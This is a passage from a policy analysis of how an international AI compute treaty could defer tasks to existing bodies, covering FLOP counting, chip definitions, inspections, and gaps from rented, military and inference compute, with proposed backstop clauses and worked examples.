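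| ICAO | Civil aviation | 193 states | About two years for a typical standard | Confidential security audits of governments |
| IMO | Shipping | About 175 states | At least 16 months from adoption to force for most technical amendments | Audits of governments |

None of them has both the United States and China as members and regular access to AI companies' secrets.

### Counting FLOP and defining chips

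Measuring FLOP is the task best suited to ISO and IEC. Their members already include the American and Chinese standards bodies, and a counting method can stay useful for years even as models change. But states would first have to decide which computation counts. In the earlier example of two identical models, that choice changed the total from 6 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25. If the treaty left that choice open, a committee that included engineers from the regulated companies would make it.

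A common method would also help countries compare reports. *Position* (2026) argues for technical protocols like ISO's alongside national laws, because one country may classify a system as low risk and another as high risk. It warns that complicated standards can favour large companies and exclude small firms and developing countries, and recommends open standards that are cheap to follow. The burden on small firms would matter less for frontier training, which few of them can afford, than for reporting rules that covered clusters as small as 16 chips.

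The Wassenaar Arrangement has a definition of fast computers, but it wouldn't work well for AI. It is based on the total speed at which a computer's processors perform operations on 64-bit numbers, weighted by processor type. AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which is only about a fifteenth of its speed for AI. Changing the definition requires consensus, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine several members introduced matching controls on advanced chip technology without waiting for the group to agree.

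A chip definition also has to keep up with manufacturers who design around it. The first American export rule, from October 2022, covered chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The US government closed this gap a year later, but DeepSeek had already obtained H800s and later trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of them. ISO usually takes three years to develop a standard, which would be much too slow. The treaty's own technical body could update the definition quickly, and members could overrule its changes.

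### The delayed European standards

The EU AI Act is the best current test of leaving AI rules to standards bodies. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act sets general requirements and leaves the detail to European standards. Once the Commission accepts and publishes a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, much as national food rules benefit from matching Codex standards.

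In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, including skipping a final vote on some drafts, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

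The Act didn't require this postponement, since companies could have complied without the standards and the Commission could have written its own "common specifications" if the standards were late. But the missing standards gave companies a strong argument for more time. Other causes were that some national regulators weren't ready and many politicians wanted lighter rules for European business.

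The work was difficult partly because the committees had to settle more than technical details. For instance, the Act requires developers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", but engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination by a hiring system is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC also work by consensus among national delegations, which slows decisions on any disputed point.

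The Act's rules for general-purpose models went faster. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a voluntary code of practice for the companies and published it in July 2025, about ten weeks late. The Commission published guidelines on counting training compute the same month, which it wrote itself instead of asking a standards body. The duties began on schedule that August. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the code concerned far fewer companies and Meta refused to sign it. Still, a small group with a deadline and a single authority above it delivered much sooner than a large committee that needed consensus.

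### Testing models

The AI safety institutes have the best mix of skills and access for evaluating models. Some of them test models before release under agreements with developers, and they can draw on their governments' classified knowledge of weapons. International standards bodies lack comparable skills and access, but they could write down test methods once the science is more settled. A formal standard now might keep weak tests in use for years.

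The institutes' access depends on trust between each government and its own companies. An American developer that lets the American institute examine an unreleased model has not agreed to share it with a Chinese institute. Even if China joined the network, each institute might have to test models at home and share only the results. Other members would then have to trust the tests or find a way to repeat them.

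ICAO and IMO could evaluate AI within their industries, for example in autopilots or ship navigation. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests ICAO develop standards for AI in aviation, and notes that the IAEA and the World Health Organization have started similar work in their fields. Such agencies might also advise on exemptions, such as for a large training run that produces a system for controlling air traffic. But an aviation agency wouldn't know whether the same run had produced a dangerous general-purpose model, so the treaty's own inspectors would need to check that.

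### Setting the threshold

A compute threshold looks technical, and treaties often put technical numbers in annexes that are easier to amend than the main text. Bradley and Kelley classify annex changes as regulatory, but ask when regulation departs so far from the original treaty that it amounts to legislation. Lowering the threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would probably count as legislation, because it would ban training runs that the members had agreed to allow.

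States could make the political choice once and leave the updates to experts. For example, they might decide to limit models to the level of ability that 10^24 FLOP produces today, and ask a panel to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. But under Barnett's range of estimates for this improvement, the threshold after one year could be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so whoever chose the estimate would largely set the limit.

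The ozone treaty's arrangement fits this task better. A panel would publish its estimate with the range of uncertainty, and governments would vote on the number by a fixed date. The countries with the most compute would need to accept the voting rule. At the International Monetary Fund, some amendments bind every member if countries with 85% of the votes agree, and the United States has enough votes to block them alone. A similar rule might reassure the United States and China, but either could then block a lower limit.

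### Inspecting sites

No existing technical body could simply take over the inspection of data centres. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other organisations. ICAO audits governments, not airlines. It publishes the results of its safety audits but shares those of its security audits only with members, in confidence. A compute treaty could use similar audits to check whether national regulators do their jobs, as in the proposals for certifying whole jurisdictions, but someone would still have to count the chips in each data centre.

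The IAEA and the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention have inspectors who enter sensitive sites. Their experience with seals, confidential records and short-notice visits would be useful. Neither organisation has a mandate to inspect computing, and neither has many staff who understand it, so having them lend experts to a new body seems more realistic than giving either the job.

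Outside bodies could more easily keep some of the records. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a forum post, proposes an international non-profit to keep a register of AI chips and their owners. The non-profit could maintain the register, but it would need governments to make companies report. Many states would also hesitate to tell a private organisation where their military chips are.

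Inspectors need both access and freedom from political pressure. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway that states deliberately give an agent, from autonomy, the independence it has in practice. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members pressed them for particular results. Compute inspectors could face similar pressure from the United States and China, which have the most to hide.

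### Judging violations and ordering a halt

A compute treaty could let inspectors publish their findings and leave its members or a court to decide whether a state has broken the rules. Technical experts can say that a site has 2,000 undeclared chips, but whether that is a clerical mistake or a violation may depend on what the state intended, and a wrong answer could start a serious dispute. Bradley and Kelley note that some monitoring bodies are only allowed to collect information, while others can declare a violation.

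International courts have trouble enforcing their judgments. The UN Security Council can enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice, but as of 2008 it had never done so (Bradley and Kelley 2008). The United States and China can each veto enforcement, so the Council could act against a small country's secret training run but not against one of theirs.

Scholefield and colleagues would let the network of AI safety institutes pause development. The institutes could supply evidence that a model is dangerous, but most of them are part of their own governments. If the other institutes outvoted the American one, the US government would still have to decide whether to stop an American company, so in practice the network could only request a pause.

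Aviation has a more practical way to carry out a decision. ICAO can't ground an airline, but its members are all expected to close their airspace to any airline that breaks the rules. Members of a compute treaty could similarly agree to stop selling chips to a violator and require cloud companies to end its access. The companies could do the technical work of cutting off access within hours. Like other threats to withhold chips, this would work much less well against a state that makes its own.

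## What gaps would deferral leave, and which treaty clauses could close them?

If a compute treaty leaves tasks to other bodies or exempts some computing, part of the world's compute will fall outside its rules. Inference and rented chips would be two of the largest gaps. Military computing may be another large one, though no government publishes its size. Treaty clauses could narrow most of these gaps by stating what happens if the other body does nothing. The most useful clauses would apply from the first day, because a model trained during a deferral still exists when the deferral ends.

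### Inference and later training

A limit on large training runs would leave out most of what AI companies do with their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly equally between inference and research, which includes training. Most of the research compute went to experiments in 2024, and if that was still true in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

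A treaty that regulated only the leading developers would miss even more. The five that Epoch AI tracks together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* also concludes that most AI compute probably goes to other users.

Chips can also switch from inference to training. Half of OpenAI's fleet is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. A tenth of that half, running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, could perform 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about eight hours. Slower connections between groups of chips could make this harder. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 closely linked chips, with outside connections fast enough to carry the text a model writes but too slow for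 the updates that chips exchange during training. A treaty could exempt inference only if it runs on chips set up this way.

That would still not limit the amount of inference, and the usual unit of compute, the H100-equivalent, understates how fast inference capacity is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents measure how fast chips do arithmetic, but inference also depends on their memory and on how fast they communicate.

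Distillation during later training, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one, creates another gap. A treaty that counted only the new model's training would miss the compute that went into the older one. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. No public estimate shows how much compute developers save through distillation.

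### Specialised models below the threshold

Nobody has a good count of dangerous models below the proposed thresholds, partly because there is no agreed test of what makes a model dangerous. But small models can be surprisingly good. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Those benchmarks test a narrow range of abilities, but a specialised model only has to be good at one thing.

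A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a pathogen even if it couldn't write ordinary text. President Biden's 2023 order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A treaty could also set a lower threshold for these models and ask an expert panel which other fields need one. This would bring in university laboratories that a frontier treaty would otherwise not cover.

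### Rented chips and countries outside the treaty

American export controls show how a gap can open around rented chips. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly specify whether renting out time on the chips counted, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies built data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries to supply Chinese customers. The US government took three years to issue a rule that clearly covered these data centres, and it now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered them.

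By then the gap was large. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of Chinese companies' compute and a third of the compute suitable for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the overall share at nearly a quarter and attributes another fifth to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. These figures are rough. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, and its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that rentals and smuggling are too opaque for a tight range.

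The new American rule also has gaps. ChinaTalk points out that it doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be another gap. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could say that its chips there only recommend videos, and somebody would have to verify that. An analyst told Hindustan Times that intermediaries might also lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan.

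Many chips are also in countries that might never join a treaty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% elsewhere. An 18% share of Stanford HAI's world total is about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 1.8 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Few frontier developers are based in those countries so far. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes nearly all estimated frontier training compute to the United States and China. But the chart assigns compute to the developer's country, so a Chinese model trained in Malaysia counts as Chinese. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

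A treaty could cover many of these chips through their owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the United States required its companies to report their chips in every country, its reports would include data centres in states that had never signed the treaty.

### Military and intelligence computing

Governments don't publish how much compute their armed forces and intelligence agencies use, so budgets are the best available clue. The Pentagon has asked for $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to build secure data centres and buy AI supercomputers (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). If Congress approved the full request and half went to H100s at their 2025 price of about $31,000, the Pentagon would get about 470,000 chips. The true number could be very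 different, because newer chips do more per dollar, and buildings and power might take more than half the money.

It is also hard to say which chips are military. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run frontier AI on its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). By September it was deploying frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In November the Army offered land on nine bases for commercial data centres with their own power plants (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

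A commercial data centre on an army base could serve both banks and soldiers. If a treaty exempted everything on the base, a company could move a forbidden training run there. The exemption should apply only to declared military jobs, and the chips should come back under the treaty when those jobs end. A defence ministry could declare the number of chips and hours without revealing what it had computed.

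### Computing that each side leaves to the other

No international body regulates compute yet, so nobody can measure what two such bodies would each leave to the other. Estimates of companies' compute suggest how a gap could arise. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for them, but includes similar chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic does pay. Under a treaty, the developer might assume that the owner reports such chips, while the owner assumes that the developer does.

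Countries' trade records can also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The discrepancy was detectable only because both countries kept records, which is a good reason for a treaty to require both the sender and the receiver to report each shipment.

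### Clauses that could close the gaps

| Gap | Best public figure | Most useful clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and later training | About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 was inference | Expiring exemption; quick technical updates |
| Specialised models below the threshold | None | Residual authority; quick technical updates |
| Rented chips | 20–25% of Chinese companies' compute | Counting in national totals; overlap rule |
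| Countries outside the treaty | About 18% of compute since 2022 is outside the US and China | Reporting by owners; residual authority over members' companies |
| Military and intelligence computing | None | Backstop; counting in national totals |
| Computing that two bodies leave to each other | None | Overlap rule; duty to report back |

The most basic clause would reserve residual authority, so that members keep the power to regulate anything they have left to another body. It could read, "Members may adopt rules for any computing that another body does not effectively regulate." This would avoid the argument over what "not undermine" means in the high-seas agreement. But the clause only permits members to act, and they might never agree to.

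A backstop applies a default rule automatically. For military compute, it could apply the treaty's training ceiling from a given date unless the separate forum has adopted binding rules by then. It would have to define "binding rules", or the forum could avoid the default by adopting meaningless ones. The treaty's members should decide whether the forum's rules qualify, and the default should apply if they can't agree.

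A backstop that only restarts the discussion is much weaker. A 2009 EU law asked the Commission to propose rules for shipping emissions if there was no international agreement by the end of 2011. There was none, and in 2013 the Commission proposed that ships monitor and report their emissions. Shipping emissions entered the EU's carbon market in 2024, twelve years after the deadline.

A duty to report back is useful if a decision depends on the report. The climate talks received reports from ICAO and IMO for decades and mostly took note of them. A compute treaty could require the body it defers to to report every six months on what it has agreed, how much compute its rules cover and what is still in dispute. After each report, the deferral would end unless the treaty's members voted by majority to continue it.

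Counting deferred compute in national totals gives a government a reason to care about it. Suppose a country may use 10^27 FLOP a year for training and its armed forces use 2 × 10^26. If the military share counts, companies can use only 8 × 10^26, so they and the defence ministry compete for the same allowance. The government could report one total for military use and keep the details secret. Counting deferred compute this way works only if the treaty caps national use, because a treaty that only limits compute per model sets no total to exceed.

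Tacit acceptance suits technical updates. For example, a new list of controlled chips could bind every member after 60 days unless a third of them objected. IMO allows at least ten months for objections, which would be too slow for chips because Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. Changes to the compute ceiling should still need a vote, because few governments would agree to be bound on such an important question just because they hadn't objected.

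Exemptions should expire, but an expiry date has little effect if those who benefit can extend it themselves. The EU's suspension of its carbon market for long-distance flights had an end date, and EU lawmakers extended it in 2014, 2017 and 2023. For methyl bromide exemptions under the Montreal Protocol, the other parties had to approve each year's amount. A compute treaty could require the same approval and reduce the maximum a country may request each year.

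An overlap rule sets out what happens when two bodies might cover the same activity. In the simplest version, both sets of rules apply and the stricter one prevails. The rule could also keep the main treaty in force until the other body confirms in writing that its rules cover the activity. For chips that a cloud company runs on behalf of a developer, the chips' owner would report by default and could stop only once the developer's report had arrived.

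### A three-year deferral of military compute

Suppose most states, including the United States and China, sign a treaty that limits each training run to 10^24 FLOP. They leave military compute to a separate forum, which decides by consensus and has three years to write rules. One member's armed forces start with 200,000 H100-equivalents and double that number every year. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI compute has grown faster than this since 2022, at 3.3-fold a year.

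After three years the armed forces have 1.6 million chips. The forum deadlocks because one member refuses to let inspectors into secret sites.

Without a backstop, the exemption would continue, and two years later the armed forces would have 6.4 million chips. At Meta's speed, a tenth of them could perform 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, about 660 times the civilian ceiling. Other governments would have to assume this was happening and might build more chips. Companies with defence contracts would also have a reason to call their next model military.

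With a backstop, the civilian ceiling applies to military training from the first day of the fourth year, and no member may add military chips. The armed forces can keep running the models they have, but they can't lawfully train larger ones. Other members would still struggle to check compliance, because 1.6 million chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 26 minutes. The backstop therefore needs to include some verification, such as slow connections between groups of chips, or few governments would trust it.

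Even this backstop comes too late for models trained in the first three years. By the end of the third year, a tenth of the armed forces' chips could perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, and a model trained with that compute would remain in use. A freeze at the number of chips held on the deadline would also reward whoever had built the most by then. Applying the ceiling and the freeze provisionally from the day the treaty takes effect, while leaving the forum free to replace them, would reduce both problems.

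| | No backstop | Backstop after three years | Provisional limits from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military chips after three years | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| Military chips after five years | 6.4 million | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| Military training above 10^24 FLOP | Always legal | Legal for three years | Never legal |
| Who gains from a deadlock | States that want no military limits | States that want strict limits | States that want strict limits |
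| Most likely way to fail | An arms race | Withdrawal near the deadline | A military power refuses to sign |

The nuclear powers have tried versions of two of these arrangements. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left underground tests to later talks, with no deadline and no rule that would apply if the talks failed. States adopted a complete ban only in 1996, after more than a thousand further underground tests, and that ban still hasn't entered into force.

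In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a longer treaty. When the freeze expired in 1977, both said they would keep to it while talks continued. This is an encouraging precedent for provisional limits, but the freeze had a serious weakness because it didn't limit warheads per missile, and both countries added more. A freeze on military chips would similarly leave armed forces free to improve their algorithms.

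### Would stricter clauses drive states away?

A government that could accept a treaty with a military exemption might refuse one that ends the exemption automatically. There is little direct evidence on how states would respond to a strict compute treaty, and the closest comes from the debate over America's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule for chip exports. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the rule could push countries such as India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia towards a rival supply of AI led by China. The United States never enforced the rule, so this warning was never tested. The rule was also one government's decision, whereas a treaty could offer its members a vote and access to chips in return for accepting limits.

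Suppose a tenth of every country's compute is military. A treaty that exempted military compute but included every country would cover 90% of the world's compute. By Epoch AI's country shares, a treaty that included military compute would cover 82% if only the United States and China joined, 90% if every country except China joined, and 28% if every country except the United States joined.

The share of compute covered is a poor guide to how strict a treaty should be. By that measure, a strict treaty without China looks as good as a lenient one that includes every country, but the United States would have little reason to accept limits that didn't bind China. The better test is whether a clause would drive away a country that the others insist on including.

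Most of the clauses would probably pass this test. Reporting back, overlap rules and quick updates to definitions require governments to do paperwork and give up some control over details. The military backstop requires much more and is the clause most likely to keep the United States or China out. If they refused it, negotiators could still ask for a yearly military total and a provisional freeze on chip numbers, which would at least let the other members see how fast the gap was growing.

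### Are deadlines measured in years too slow?

The opposite objection is that a three-year deadline is far too long for frontier AI. If new computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, the chips sold each quarter will have 16 times as much total computing power after three years as at the start. If algorithms also improve at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, each operation will achieve 27 times as much. In the military example, the stock of chips grew eightfold in that time, so with those better algorithms the armed forces could do the equivalent of 216 times as much training as on the first day.

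Shorter deadlines would help only up to a point. The US government alone took three years to close the rental gap in its own export rules, and a forum of rival states is unlikely to be faster. Nearly all of that time passed before the government made its decision, and the new rule then took effect within days. A default rule agreed in advance would remove the wait for a decision.

A treaty could also end a deferral when the exempt compute reaches a certain size. The deferral might last three years or until declared military chips doubled, whichever came first. In the example, the armed forces would reach that limit after one year. If they stopped adding chips, the forum would have its full three years. The trigger depends on honest declarations, and a government could stay below it by renting chips from a contractor, so rented chips would have to count too.

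Fast defaults also carry a risk, because a rule written in advance may suit the technology badly by the time it applies. A ceiling that seems cautious when the treaty is signed could later ban harmless systems or permit dangerous ones. This is a reason to let members replace a default easily, by a vote that no single state can block, while keeping it in force until they do. The United States and China would probably demand a veto over any replacement, and if they got one, the default could last much longer than its drafters intended.
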